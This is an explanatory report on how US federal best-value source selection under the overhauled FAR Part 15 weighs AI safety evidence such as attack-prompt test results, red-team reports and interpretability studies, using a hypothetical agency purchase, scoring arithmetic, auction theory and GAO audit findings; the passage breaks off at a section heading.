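# Does best-value source selection reward AI safety and rigorous evaluation?

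## How the government picks a winner, and what safety evidence a bidder can offer

Source selection is the process by which a US federal agency compares competing offers and chooses a contractor. It is governed by the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for purchases by executive agencies. Part 15 of the FAR, on contracting by negotiation, covers the largest purchases. The aim is best value, meaning the expected outcome that gives the government the greatest overall benefit. An agency can pursue best value by paying more for a better offer or by taking the cheapest offer that meets the minimum requirements, and it must announce its approach before bids come in.

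Federal agencies buy AI systems through best-value source selection, among other methods. Developers and outside testers produce evidence about whether these systems behave safely, including test scores, reports of deliberate attacks (red-teaming), and studies of a model's internal workings (interpretability). That evidence costs money and takes time, so a bidder has to charge a higher price or set a later delivery date. Whether the extra spending can win a contract depends first on the rules of the competition.

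### One purchase, from requirement to award

An imaginary civilian agency that pays disability benefits wants an AI assistant for its caseworkers. Program staff require software that summarizes medical files, drafts letters to claimants, goes live within six months of award, and keeps one claimant's records from another even when a user tries to trick it. To test the last requirement, the agency will send the assistant 1,000 attack prompts, which are messages that try to extract someone else's data. The assistant must withstand at least 95 percent of them.

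The agency then publishes a request for proposals. The current rules for writing one are in an overhauled version of Part 15, which the FAR Council, the interagency body in charge of the regulation, has posted online as *FAR Overhaul*. Section 15.104 requires the agency to name every evaluation factor that will affect the award, and the factors must "support meaningful differentiation between competing proposals." The agency must consider price, except in certain multi-winner contracts at the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard, and must assess quality through at least one non-price factor. It must also consider past performance unless the contracting officer (the official who signs for the government) records a reason to leave it out. Beyond that, agency officials have broad discretion, and the section neither requires nor prohibits an AI safety factor.

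The benefits agency chooses four factors: technical approach, safety and security, past performance, and price. It must disclose their relative importance, and it ranks the three non-price factors in that order. It must also state whether all the non-price factors, when combined, are significantly more important than price, approximately equal to it, or significantly less important. It need not give percentages, and Part 15 does not define "significantly." Safety could rank second and still carry little weight if the agency has stated that the non-price factors combined are significantly less important than price.

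Four companies bid.

| Bidder | Price | Delivery | Attack prompts withstood (minimum 950 of 1,000) | Other safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | $8.0 million | 3 months | 960 | System card for the commercial model it builds on |
| Birch | $9.2 million | 5 months | 990 | The same system card, and an outside red-team report on the finished assistant |
| Cedar | $12.5 million | 6 months | 998 | Its own system card, two red-team reports, an interpretability study |
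| Dogwood | $7.1 million | 3 months | 910 | None |

One official, the source selection authority, is responsible for the choice. This is the contracting officer unless the agency head appoints someone else. The authority assembles an evaluation team with whatever contracting, legal, logistics, technical and other expertise the purchase requires, approves the selection approach before the agency issues the request for proposals, and ensures that evaluators consider only the published factors. AI testing is not listed as a separate area of expertise, so whether anyone on the team can read a red-team report critically depends on whom the authority recruits.

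When an agency can weigh quality against price in a competition, its evaluators assess each bidder's ability to do the work and record relative strengths, deficiencies, significant weaknesses and risks. A deficiency is any part of an offer that fails to conform to a material requirement, such as Dogwood's 910. A weakness is a flaw in the proposal that increases the risk of unsuccessful performance, and it is significant if it increases that risk appreciably. Part 15 does not define a strength. This could matter to a company like Birch, because an honest red-team report lists the attacks that worked, and an evaluator may record any that remain open as weaknesses. Ash commissioned no such report, so the evaluators have less to write down. In his November 2025 review, *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15*, Vernon Edwards complained that the definition of a weakness depends on the word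 "flaw," which could mean almost anything.

The agency may award the contract without negotiating if its request allowed for that. Otherwise, the contracting officer selects the proposals best suited to further talks, called the competitive range, and negotiates with each of those bidders, raising at least their deficiencies and significant weaknesses. If the request promised credit for exceeding a mandatory minimum, the officer may negotiate for more performance above it. The officer may also suggest that a bidder would be more competitive if it removed the excess and lowered its price, provided the excess is not integral to the design. The officer could make either suggestion to Cedar about its second red-team exercise. A bidder that forgot to include its test results is worse off, because the brief exchanges that Part 15 calls clarifications cannot cure a material omission.

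Finally, the source selection authority compares the proposals against all the published criteria and decides. The decision must reflect that official's independent judgment, and the file must contain the reasons, including the benefits associated with any additional cost. The official does not have to quantify the tradeoff. In the benefits case, the official could write that thirty fewer leaks per thousand attacks justify Birch's higher price, without estimating what a leak costs. A losing bidder may then challenge the award in a bid protest.

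### What each method does with quality above the minimum

The same four bids produce different winners under different selection methods. Three methods have their own sections in the overhauled Part 15, but agencies may combine methods or devise others.

Under lowest price technically acceptable, or LPTA, the agency publishes minimum requirements and awards to the cheapest offer that meets them. Dogwood fails the requirements, and Ash wins. Birch gets no credit for blocking thirty more attacks, and Cedar gets none for its red-team reports, because the evaluators judge only whether an offer is acceptable. They rate even past performance only as pass or fail. Safety is a gate, a condition that a bidder must meet but gets no credit for exceeding. It can still affect the award through the minimum the agency sets. Had the minimum been 990 instead of 950, Ash would have failed and Birch would have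 won as the cheapest offer left. Congress has restricted LPTA, particularly for purchases that are mainly information technology services.

A tradeoff lets the agency choose an offer that is neither the cheapest nor the best rated, so long as the benefits of a higher-priced offer merit the additional cost. Ash, Birch and Cedar could each win. Birch charges $1.2 million (15 percent) more than Ash, and in return the agency gets thirty fewer failures per thousand attacks and an outsider's account of how the assistant failed and what Birch did about it. Cedar charges $3.3 million more than Birch and blocks eight more attacks per thousand. An official might reasonably pay the extra for Birch but not the further extra for Cedar. Of the three methods, only the tradeoff involves deciding how much a given increase in safety is worth, and only in a tradeoff does the announced balance between price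 and the other factors really affect the choice.

The third method is called highest technically rated with a fair and reasonable price. To use it, the agency must determine in advance that weighing price against quality would bring no advantage and that the purchase warrants any fair and reasonable price for the highest quality. Evaluators rate every proposal on the non-price factors, and the source selection authority checks the price of the top-rated one. If that price is fair and reasonable, the bidder wins; if not, the authority moves to the next proposal. If Cedar ranks first overall and its $12.5 million price is fair and reasonable, it wins, and the agency doesn't weigh whether eight blocked attacks are worth $3.3 million. Quality above the minimum counts without limit under this method, but the ranking combines all the non-price factors, so a rival with a slightly thinner safety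 record and a much stronger technical approach could still rank first.

Delivery time can be a requirement or an evaluation factor. The benefits agency required delivery within six months, so a bidder that needed a seventh month to finish its red-teaming would have a deficiency, and Ash gets no advantage over Cedar for delivering in three months instead of six. If the agency had instead made early delivery an evaluation factor in a tradeoff, Birch and Cedar would have had to show that their testing was worth the extra time as well as the money.

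### The old rules and the new

Two versions of these rules are in circulation. The older is the codified regulation, *Subpart 15.1* (2025), in an edition effective October 1, 2025. Its section 15.101 describes a "best value continuum" and names two methods, the tradeoff process (15.101-1) and LPTA (15.101-2). Under this section, price may dominate when an agency can define its requirement clearly and the risk of failure is minimal. Technical quality and past performance may increasingly dominate as the requirement becomes vaguer, involves more development work or carries more performance risk. A purchase of a new kind of AI system would often be closer to the second case.

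The newer version stems from an April 2025 executive order, Restoring Common Sense to Federal Procurement, under which the FAR is to keep only what statute requires or sound purchasing needs. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) describes the result as the most comprehensive rewrite of the regulation in over 40 years and a move from detailed rules toward principles. Unusually, the new text was put into use before the formal rulemaking. The FAR Council posted model text online part by part, and agencies then had 30 days, according to the National Law Review, to put each part into effect through class deviations, which are standing authorizations to depart from the codified regulation. The Defense Department, which now uses the name Department of War, told its contracting officers in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition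 Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026) to follow the overhauled text instead of the codified one from March 16, 2026.

In June 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) announced the first of three packages of proposed rules meant to make the changes permanent. OMB's procurement policy chief, Kevin Rhodes, said federal buying should be judged by whether agencies deliver capability faster, attract stronger competition and get better value. Part 15 followed in the second package, on September 18, with comments due by October 19. By then most of the government was already applying the overhauled Part 15, although it was still only a proposed rule. The law firm Wiley reported on September 25, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, that virtually all federal agencies had adopted the deviations and that the FAR Council had given no date for a final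 rule.

Much of the substance on choosing a winner carries over. The test for a tradeoff is nearly word for word the same, except that the "perceived" benefits of a higher-priced offer are now "anticipated" benefits. The conditions on LPTA remain, as does the three-way statement about price, now in section 15.104. The changes are larger in section 15.103, which replaces the old 15.101. It drops the rule of thumb about vague and risky requirements, leaving only the general remark that the importance of price varies. An official can still give quality the most weight in an AI purchase, but can no longer cite that rule of thumb for support.

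Section 15.103 also adds the highest-rated method and phased acquisition, as the side-by-side tables of contents in Edwards's review show. Phased acquisition splits a complex or high-risk purchase into parts, with separate awards at each phase and room to adjust the requirement in between. The agency must set out the phases in its request, describe how it will evaluate proposals, and publish any criteria for moving on to the next phase. The benefits agency could use this to pay Ash, Birch and Cedar for a two-month trial on old case files, and carry forward only those whose assistants met a published safety standard. Safety evidence would then come from the agency's own trial, and a weak result could end a company's bid before the agency compared final prices. The regulation also allows a milder screening step. The agency can advise companies early on that they are unlikely to be viable competitors,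 but those companies may still bid.

The Department of War's supplement adds some evaluation factors for defense purchases. Contracting officers must include a factor on supply chain risk when they buy information technology for certain sensitive systems. When they buy fuel for overseas contingency operations, they should consider a tradeoff that includes anticorruption training and compliance among the factors. Neither provision concerns AI safety, but both show that companies can compete on their precautions as well as on the performance of their products.

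### Four kinds of safety evidence

Edwards divides a proposal into an offer, which consists of promises, and information, which doesn't commit the bidder to anything. Much of what evaluators score is information, and Edwards faults the overhaul for continuing to blur the two. Nearly all safety evidence is information. Birch's result of 990 blocked attacks, for example, describes one version of its software on one day. A commitment to stay above 990 on the same test after every update would be a promise, and the agency could enforce it if the contract included it.

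**Benchmark and capability tests.** A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Safety benchmarks measure things like how often a model complies with harmful requests, invents facts, or gives away private data. A capability test checks whether a system can do a particular task, including tasks its developer would prefer it couldn't do, such as writing working malware. Academic groups and nonprofits write many of these tests. AI developers run them on their own models before release, and specialist firms and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own tests.

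A bid could contain a table of test scores, along with the model version, the date, the settings and the name of whoever ran the test. Without those details, two companies' scores are hard to compare. An agency can partly avoid this problem by writing its own test and giving it to every bidder under the same conditions, as the benefits agency did. The *FAR Overhaul* text lets bidders perform sample tasks in an oral presentation if the agency keeps a record of what it relied on, so the test could also be given live.

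**Red-team reports.** Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses. The testers may be the developer's staff, hired specialists, government experts or other AI systems. They improvise rather than repeat fixed questions as a benchmark does. They mainly produce a list of findings that records what they tried, what happened, how serious it was, and whether a fix held when they tried again. A useful report in a bid would also state how many people took part, for how long, and with what access to the system, because a short list of findings can mean that the system is robust or that the testers didn't search thoroughly. Companies often hesitate to hand over the details because they amount to instructions for an attack. Procurement rules offer some protection by barring officials from revealing one bidder's technical solution or confidential methods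 to another.

**Interpretability findings.** A modern AI model is a very large network of numbers set by training, and its answers do not show how it arrived at them. Interpretability researchers study the network itself. They may train a small detector, called a probe, to recognize a pattern of internal activity that accompanies, for instance, a false statement. They may also find the activity that corresponds to a concept, alter it, and check whether the model's behavior changes as they predicted. This work requires access to the model's internals. Developers have it, as does anyone studying a model whose internals are public, but a company that rents a closed model over the internet usually does not. Cedar built its own model, so it can submit a study that Ash and Birch could not easily match. The study might explain why the assistant sometimes confuses two claimants, or describe a monitor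 that will run alongside the assistant and flag suspicious activity. Of the four kinds of evidence, this is the least like an ordinary evaluation factor, because there is no common scale for it and the evaluators would need a specialist to tell a strong study from one that only looks strong.

A **system card** is a document that a developer publishes about a model, usually at release. It typically describes the model's intended uses, safeguards and known limits, and summarizes the developer's benchmark and red-team results, sometimes with interpretability work. A bidder can attach it with almost no extra work. It is a convenient summary for the evaluators but not separate evidence, since most of it is the developer's own account of the kinds of tests described above.

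A system card also describes a model, while an agency generally buys a product built around a model, with its own instructions, data connections and filters. Ash and Birch build on the same commercial model and attach the same card, so the card gives neither an advantage. Their scores differ by thirty attacks in a thousand because of what each company added to the model, and only the agency's own test and Birch's red-team report cover those additions. It is also hard to know how far to trust the results from any of the four kinds of evidence.

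## What the arithmetic and economics of weighting predict

Evaluators must turn the safety evidence in a bid into a score or rating before it can affect the award, even when they trust that evidence. A factor's stated weight is the importance the solicitation gives it, while its effective weight is its influence on the result once the offers are rated. The two can differ greatly because a factor affects the ranking only when offers receive different ratings on it. If safety counts for 15 points out of 100 and every bidder scores 13, safety has no effect on who wins.

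### The premium that a safety lead can offset

Suppose an agency scores offers out of 100, with 40 points for price, 15 for safety, and 45 for technical approach and past performance. The cheapest eligible offer gets all 40 price points. Every other offer gets 40 times the lowest price divided by its own price, so a $10 million offer gets 32 points if the lowest price is $8 million. Federal officials usually weigh price against quality by judgment rather than by formula, but a formula makes it easy to see how many quality points offset a given difference in price.

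Take two offers with the same score on the other 45 points. One is the cheapest. The other costs a fraction p more and leads on safety by d points. Its price score is 40 / (1 + p), so the higher price costs it 40p / (1 + p) points. The offers tie when the safety lead equals that loss:

d = 40p / (1 + p)

Solving for p gives the break-even premium:

p = d / (40 − d)

A lead of 2 points offsets a premium of 2/(40 − 2), or about 5.3 percent, over the cheapest offer. A lead of 5 points offsets 14 percent, a lead of 10 offsets 33 percent, and the largest possible lead, 15, offsets 60 percent. A different price weight would replace the 40 in this formula. If price counted for only 20 points, the 2-point lead would offset 11 percent.

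Suppose Ash ($8.0 million), Birch ($9.2 million) and Cedar ($12.5 million) tie on everything except price and safety. To offset their higher prices, Birch needs 5.2 more safety points than Ash, and Cedar needs 14.4 more than Ash. The three withstood 960, 990 and 998 of the benefits agency's 1,000 attack prompts, and the winner depends on how the agency converts those results into points.

| Rule for awarding the 15 safety points | Ash: price plus safety | Birch: price plus safety | Cedar: price plus safety | Winner |
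|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to attacks withstood, counting from zero | 54.4 | 49.6 | 40.6 | Ash |
| In proportion to attacks withstood above the minimum of 950 | 43.0 | 46.8 | 40.0 | Birch |
| 15 times the fewest leaks, divided by the bidder's own leaks | 40.8 | 37.8 | 40.6 | Ash |

When points are counted from zero, any offer that meets the minimum already has 14.25 of the 15 points, so only the last 0.75 can separate eligible bidders. Birch's lead of 0.45 points would offset a premium of about $91,000, but Birch charges $1.2 million more than Ash. Counting from the minimum lets all 15 points separate the bidders, and Birch's lead grows to 9 points, enough to offset a 29 percent premium. The leak formula mainly rewards the bidder with the fewest leaks. Birch has ten leaks, a quarter as many as Ash, and scores only 2.25 points more, while Cedar has two leaks and scores 12 points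 more than Birch.

Price scores bunch together too. If every bid is within 5 percent of the lowest, price separates the bidders by at most 1.9 points despite its stated weight of 40, so a 2-point lead on safety wins. A small safety factor is therefore most likely to decide the award when bidders charge similar prices.

Under the ratio formula, the price of an ineligible bid can also change who wins the contract. Suppose Birch leads Ash by exactly 5 safety points. If the agency calculates price scores from Ash's price, Birch scores 5.2 points lower than Ash on price, and Ash wins. If the agency instead uses the $7.1 million bid by Dogwood, which failed the minimum, that gap shrinks to 4.6 points and Birch wins.

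### The same compression in words

Many agencies rate quality in words or colors. Under the standard tables in DoD's *Department of Defense Source Selection Procedures* (2016), an "Acceptable" proposal shows an adequate approach. A "Good" proposal shows a thorough approach and has at least one strength, and an "Outstanding" proposal shows an exceptional approach and has multiple strengths. When evaluators combine quality and risk in one rating, "Outstanding" also requires a low risk of unsuccessful performance.

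Evaluators at the benefits agency might credit Birch with one strength for its test result and another for its outside red-team report, and rate it Outstanding on safety. Cedar has a better test result, a second red-team report and an interpretability study, but it would get the same rating because Outstanding is the highest. Auditors have found such ties in real awards. The differences are recorded only in the evaluators' written findings, so they affect the award only if the deciding official considers those findings as well as the rating.

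Safety evidence can also be hidden by a broader rating. If safety is one part of a technical factor, a bidder with two strengths in its user interface may earn the same Outstanding as one with two strengths in security. The U.S. Army's *Army Source Selection Supplement* (2024) requires the team to specify whether it will rate each subfactor or only the factor as a whole. Rating safety separately keeps it visible, but the Army also tells teams to keep factors to a minimum because extra ones dilute the differences that matter. Factors must also help to distinguish between proposals, under both the overhauled Part 15 and the older *15.304 Evaluation factors and significant subfactors*. A separate safety factor is therefore easier to defend when the agency has reason to expect bidders to differ on safety.

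Attaching numbers to the words doesn't remove the problem. In *Numerical Scoring in Source Selection*, Edwards and Nash (2022) analyzed an Air Force competition for training and support services in which evaluators gave each proposal 0, 3, 4 or 5 on six criteria. Zero meant a deficiency, so the lowest acceptable score was 3. If the benefits agency put its 15 safety points on that scale, acceptable offers could score only 9, 12 or 15. The largest possible lead among them would be 6 points, which would offset a price premium of 18 percent instead of the 60 percent that the stated weight implies.

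The Air Force gave the winner a total combined score of 443.33 at a price of $140.0 million, and the challenger 382.5 at $112.1 million. Its evaluators wrote that the government would gain 14.7 percent in technical superiority for a 22.1 percent higher price. Both percentages are the gap between the two offers divided by their average. Measured the usual way, against the cheaper offer, the price premium was 24.9 percent.

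Edwards and Nash have a more basic objection to the 14.7 percent. The scores were labels for ordered categories, like grades of mineral hardness. The step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 4 to 5, and one proposal that scores 4 may be clearly better than another. A percentage calculated from such labels doesn't measure how much more the government would get for its $27.9 million. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears bid protests, upheld the challenge to this tradeoff. Finer scores such as 4.1 and 4.2, or grades such as "Good+", would show more of the differences between proposals, but the official would still have to work out what those differences meant in practice.

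### Why bidders seldom see the exchange rate

Numerical scoring was once common. According to Edwards and Nash, some agencies restricted or banned it after a run of protests in the 1970s and 1980s, although GAO never objected to it in principle. In a 1982 law review article they quote, James Babin observed that subjective ratings had drawn far fewer protests and that color codes seemed to leave officials more discretion. They also quote the decision analysts Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards, who defended numerical scoring on the grounds that judgments are imprecise in any form and numbers at least make them easy to combine.

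The Defense Department (DoD) barred numerical and percentage weights in its 2016 procedures. DoD's *PGI 215.3*, a guidance page for contracting officers, directed defense buyers to a later edition, dated August 20, 2022. The Army repeated the ban in its December 2024 supplement and told teams to use priority statements, which rank each factor against the others. The ban's current status is less certain because a March 2026 DoD class deviation replaced the guidance that pointed buyers to the 2022 edition. Civilian practice varies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *2015.304 Evaluation factors*, allows numerical weights if the solicitation states them.

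Without numerical weights, a bidder might learn that safety matters more than past performance and that the non-price factors together matter about as much as price, but it can't calculate a break-even premium from that. A company deciding whether to add $300,000 of red-teaming to its bid has to guess how the official will value the result. DoD acknowledged in 2016 that bidders in an ordinary tradeoff do not know how much more the government would pay for performance above the minimum.

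### Value Adjusted Total Evaluated Price

The same procedures include a method called Value Adjusted Total Evaluated Price, which removes much of the guesswork. The agency states in its request for proposals what a better result is worth, as a dollar amount or a percentage of the price. DoD's ban on numerical weights doesn't cover these values, because they are prices for results rather than weights for factors.

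For each result that earns credit, the agency sets a minimum, called the threshold, and a level where credit stops increasing, called the objective. Evaluators reject any offer that misses a threshold. They then subtract each remaining bidder's credit from its price and compare the adjusted prices. The agency uses the credit only for this comparison and pays the winner the price it proposed.

In one DoD example, a bidder asks $1,000 and offers a feature for which the agency has promised a $20 credit. Another asks $990 and offers only the minimum. The adjusted prices are $980 and $990, so the first bidder wins and is paid $1,000. A third bidder, who asks $950 and also offers the feature, fails a minimum requirement and is eliminated before the agency considers any credit. Another DoD example allows much larger credits, up to 40 percent of the price.

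The method is easiest to apply to physical quantities. In a helmet purchase described by the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), bidders submitted 94 finished helmets and claimed a weight for each size. The government checked the claims, and a published table set the price adjustment.

The benefits agency could do the same with leaks, meaning attack prompts that succeed. It already allows at most 50 leaks per 1,000 attack prompts. Suppose it sets an objective of 10 and offers $50,000 for each leak below 50.

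| Bidder | Proposed price | Leaks per 1,000 prompts | Credit | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | $8.0 million | 40 | $0.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Birch | $9.2 million | 10 | $2.0 million | $7.2 million |
| Cedar | $12.5 million | 2 | $2.0 million | $10.5 million |

Birch wins and receives $9.2 million. It charges $1.2 million more than Ash for 30 fewer leaks, or $40,000 per avoided leak, so it beats Ash only if the agency's credit per avoided leak is higher than that. Cedar gets no credit for its last eight avoided leaks. Even if the agency lowered the objective to zero, Cedar would beat Birch only if the agency valued each avoided leak at more than $412,500. Cedar could have worked out most of this before bidding and decided whether its extra testing was worth including.

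The agency has to justify the $50,000. If it expects 2,000 real attacks over the life of the contract, one fewer leak per thousand prevents two real leaks. If each would cost $25,000 to investigate and fix, the credit is $50,000. This assumes real attacks resemble those in the test. The test result also varies by chance, and a rerun with three more leaks would raise Birch's adjusted price by $150,000, half its margin over Ash.

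DoD requires the contract to include any performance for which a bidder received credit. Birch would be bound to its ten leaks per thousand, so the test result would become a promise in Edwards's sense. The agency would still need to specify when to repeat the test and which prompts to use.

An interpretability study has no obvious unit that an agency could put a dollar value on. The procedures let an agency give dollar credits for some results and judge others by relative importance. The Army recommends subjective tradeoffs for most of its purchases. It considers dollar credits most suitable for items still under development, when the government can quantify the value of better performance.

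### How bidders respond to a published reward

Economists call this kind of competition a scoring auction. Firms bid on price and quality together, and the best score wins. Yeon-Koo Che's *Design Competition Through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993) analyzes how firms bid in one. In Che's model, each firm knows its own cost of producing quality but not its rivals' costs, which are independent draws from the same distribution. The buyer publishes a rule that assigns a money value s(q) to each quality level q and subtracts the price. Value Adjusted Total Evaluated Price has essentially this form, but the ratio formula with 40 price points does not, because the value of a dollar under that formula depends on the lowest bid.

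Che found that a firm's choice of quality doesn't depend on its rivals. The firm picks the quality that maximizes s(q) minus its cost, because that quality earns it the most profit at any given score. Competition determines how much of that difference the firm keeps. If s(q) matches the buyer's true valuation, firms improve quality until another dollar of spending would add less than a dollar of value to the buyer.

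In Che's model, a buyer that wants the best deal for itself should commit to a scoring rule that gives quality somewhat less credit than it is worth to the buyer. Generous credit for quality lets the most efficient firms keep larger profits, and reducing it lets the buyer recover part of them. A safety weight below the full value of safety may therefore be sensible bargaining, if the agency chose it for that reason.

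John Asker and Estelle Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of Scoring Auctions*, extended the analysis to firms that differ in several ways at once. One bidder might be good at red-teaming but have high costs for connecting software to agency records. How strongly each firm competes still depends on a single number, the largest gap it can create between its offer's value under the scoring rule and the cost of delivering it. They also showed that if the rule reflects the buyer's real preferences, the buyer can expect to do at least as well with a scoring auction as with a price-only competition with minimum quality standards, which is how lowest price technically acceptable works.

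The theory predicts that a bidder will pay for red-teaming until another round would cost more than the credit it earns. Suppose a round of testing and repairs costs $300,000 and removes ten leaks. At $50,000 per leak, it earns $500,000 in credit, so the bidder pays for it. If a second round would cost the same but remove only three leaks, it would earn $150,000, so the bidder stops. A red-teaming report that leads to no measured improvement earns no credit, however thorough it is.

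These predictions assume that firms choose quality for each contract. A company that sells one AI model to many buyers settles much of the model's behavior in training, before it sees a given solicitation. If a better round of safety training costs $5 million, a single agency's $500,000 credit won't cover it. Eleven such credits would, if the company expected to win all eleven contracts and the agencies rewarded the same improvement. A vendor can also spread the cost of existing evidence across its customers, so Cedar need not charge the benefits agency for its whole interpretability study.

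The theory fits Birch's work better, because Birch tested an assistant built for this agency. The theory also assumes that firms have independent costs, whereas Ash and Birch depend on the same underlying model and share its weaknesses. Even so, an agency that can't influence how developers train their models can still choose the safest model on offer. Its weighting can change who wins without making any developer's next model safer. Field and laboratory studies have measured the effects of scoring quality in other kinds of purchasing.

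### Effort moves toward the measure

In Che's model, firms compete on a quality that the buyer can fully observe. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) asked what happens when a buyer or employer can measure only part of what it wants. One of their examples is a teacher paid by test scores, who may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

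In their model, an agent divides effort between tasks, and the employer pays a fixed amount plus a reward tied to a noisy measure. The agent dislikes risk and would do some of each task without a reward. When the employer can measure only the first of two tasks, the best reward per unit of measured performance is:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from slightly more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how quickly each becomes harder as the agent does more of the other. The agent's aversion to risk is r, and the noise in the measure is σ².

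If the tasks compete for the same time, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward for measured work falls. For example, if both tasks are equally valuable, there is no noise, and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, then the employer should pay half of what the measured work is worth. Stronger competition between the tasks can reduce the best reward to zero. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and a stronger reward improves both.

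In red-teaming, the measured task might be blocking a known family of attack prompts, and the unmeasured task might be searching for failures that nobody has listed. A bidder with four security engineers could move three of them from open-ended search to the announced test. Its score would improve, but it would know less about its other weaknesses. The theory would support rewarding that test less, or using undisclosed prompts that require broader preparation. If the fixes made for the test also stop unfamiliar attacks, the agency can reward it more heavily.

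In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the agent works for one employer and earns more for each improvement. A bidder either wins the contract or doesn't, and it may have thousands of other customers. One agency's test gives a large developer little reason to reassign its staff, who must keep searching for problems that could cause an incident and alarm those other customers. If many buyers reward the same public benchmark, their incentives add up, and the developer may tune its base model to that benchmark. A company that rents the model can't redirect the developer's effort and can only shift its own work on filters, instructions and data access.

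### Quality that the contract cannot specify

Some aspects of quality are hard to describe in any contract. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny used this problem to study when a government should contract out a service, with prisons as the main case. In their model, the provider can look for ways to cut costs, which may also damage quality, and for ways to improve quality. The contract can't specify either in advance.

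A private contractor keeps the savings from cutting costs but doesn't bear the damage to quality, so it cuts too much. It also invests too little in improvements, because it has to renegotiate with the government to be paid for them, and the model assumes the two split the gain equally. A public employee has weaker incentives both to cut costs and to make improvements, because the government must approve any change and the employee receives only part of the benefit. Contracting out works best when improvements matter a great deal and a contract or competition can control damage to quality, while public provision is better when cost cutting could do serious harm that the contract can't prevent.

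A promise of "independent red-teaming before each major update" leaves much unspecified, including how experienced the testers must be. If the winner budgeted $300,000 for each exercise in its bid and then hires less experienced testers for $100,000, it keeps $200,000 and may still satisfy the contract's wording. The agency would have paid a premium at award for care it never received. The vendor may also have too little incentive to develop a better testing method during the contract. If the method would cost the vendor $600,000 and be worth $1 million to the agency, an equal split of that value gives the vendor only $500,000, so it won't develop the method.

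Selling to many buyers weakens the second prediction more than the first. A vendor can use an improved method across its whole business, so its reward doesn't depend on one agency. A vendor that skimps on the base model could also lose other customers if they find out. But other customers mostly can't see the work of testers assigned to a single agency's assistant, so the vendor can economize there without much damage to its reputation. A vendor may also update a shared model for everyone at once, and a small customer may be unable to refuse the change.

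The original model compares hiring a private contractor with having the government provide the whole service. Few agencies could build a competitive AI model, but an agency can take over part of the job by hiring its own red team and testing every update. The vendor then gains nothing by skimping on those tests, though the agency must pay for them and find people who can do them well.

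## What audits of past awards found

Officials rarely publish how much more they will pay for higher quality, but their past decisions give some idea. GAO, which also audits federal agencies for Congress, issued five reports between 2010 and 2019 on how agencies choose between offers. Only the first recorded how much extra the government paid for better offers. None of the five covers AI. Their samples are mostly purchases such as construction, fuel, equipment maintenance and computer support, so they show how officials treat quality in general, but how they treat safety in only a few cases.

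### A sample of large defense contracts

GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2010) covers new, competitive contracts on which the Defense Department committed at least $25 million in fiscal year 2009. The auditors found 363 of them in the federal procurement database and drew a random sample of 160. They discarded 31 because the database had key details wrong, such as whether there had been a competition. For the remaining 129, they read the solicitations and the memos in which officials explained their choices.

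The department used a tradeoff for 88 of the 129 contracts. In 60 of those 88, the non-price factors combined counted for more than price. In the other 28, price counted at least as much as all the other factors combined. Nearly all of those 28 were construction projects, such as a runway or a maintenance building. The announced rules therefore usually favored a bidder with a strong technical offer.

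Evaluators considered past performance in 82 percent of the tradeoffs and technical merit in 65 percent. The next most common factors were the use of small businesses (56 percent), experience (47 percent) and management (44 percent). Safety was not among the five, although evaluators sometimes considered it under another factor. Army Corps of Engineers officials in New Orleans, who were managing construction after Hurricane Katrina, told GAO that tradeoffs helped them assess whether builders could meet safety and schedule requirements.

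Agencies often counted speed as a merit. The Army needed roadside bomb detectors within six months of award. When it ordered infrared vision equipment for Iraq and Afghanistan, the main evaluation factor was the contractor's ability to meet the delivery requirements. In such a competition, a vendor that spends two more months on red-teaming is less competitive on quality as well as on price. Many staff also told the auditors that the tradeoff process often takes 18 to 24 months, long enough for an AI vendor to have replaced the model it tested for its bid.

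### Premiums paid and declined

In 20 of the 88 tradeoffs, officials had no premium to consider, because only one vendor was in contention or the contract had several winners. In 29 of the remaining 68, the winning offer had both the lowest price and the highest non-price rating. In 21, the department paid premiums totaling more than $230 million. In 18, officials passed over a better-rated offer for a cheaper one and avoided more than $800 million in extra cost.

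In 39 competitions, therefore, no bidder offered both the highest quality and the lowest price. GAO sorted these competitions by price premium, which it defined as the difference between the winner's price and that of the bidder next in line.

| Premium at stake | Officials paid it | Officials declined it | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 percent | 12 | 1 | 92 percent |
| 5 to 20 percent | 7 | 6 | 54 percent |
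| More than 20 percent | 2 | 11 | 15 percent |

Officials almost always accepted small premiums and seldom accepted large ones. The premiums they paid averaged about $11 million, and those they declined averaged about $44 million. Birch's 15 percent premium over Ash falls in the middle row, where officials were almost evenly split. Cedar charges 36 percent more than Birch and 56 percent more than Ash. Officials accepted premiums above 20 percent in only 2 of 13 decisions.

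Each row contains only 13 decisions, so the percentages are rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for the middle row runs from about 25 to 81 percent. The first row's interval starts at 64 percent and the last row's ends at 45 percent, so the difference between small and large premiums is unlikely to be due to chance.

GAO did not publish how much better the more expensive offers were. Officials may have declined the large premiums because those bidders offered little more than their rivals, in which case a vendor with a large safety lead would have a good chance of winning. But officials may instead have been reluctant to pay over 20 percent extra for anything, which would leave such a vendor with a poor chance.

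Marine Corps and Army officials told GAO that informal rules of thumb about price premiums can influence awards, so habit may have played some part in these results. A company could therefore invest heavily in testing without knowing that the official choosing the winner considers a 10 percent premium the limit. At the time, the Department of Defense had no guidance or training on when a premium is worth paying. GAO recommended case studies on the question, and the department acted on the recommendation in August 2012.

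### The premium for burn-resistant clothing

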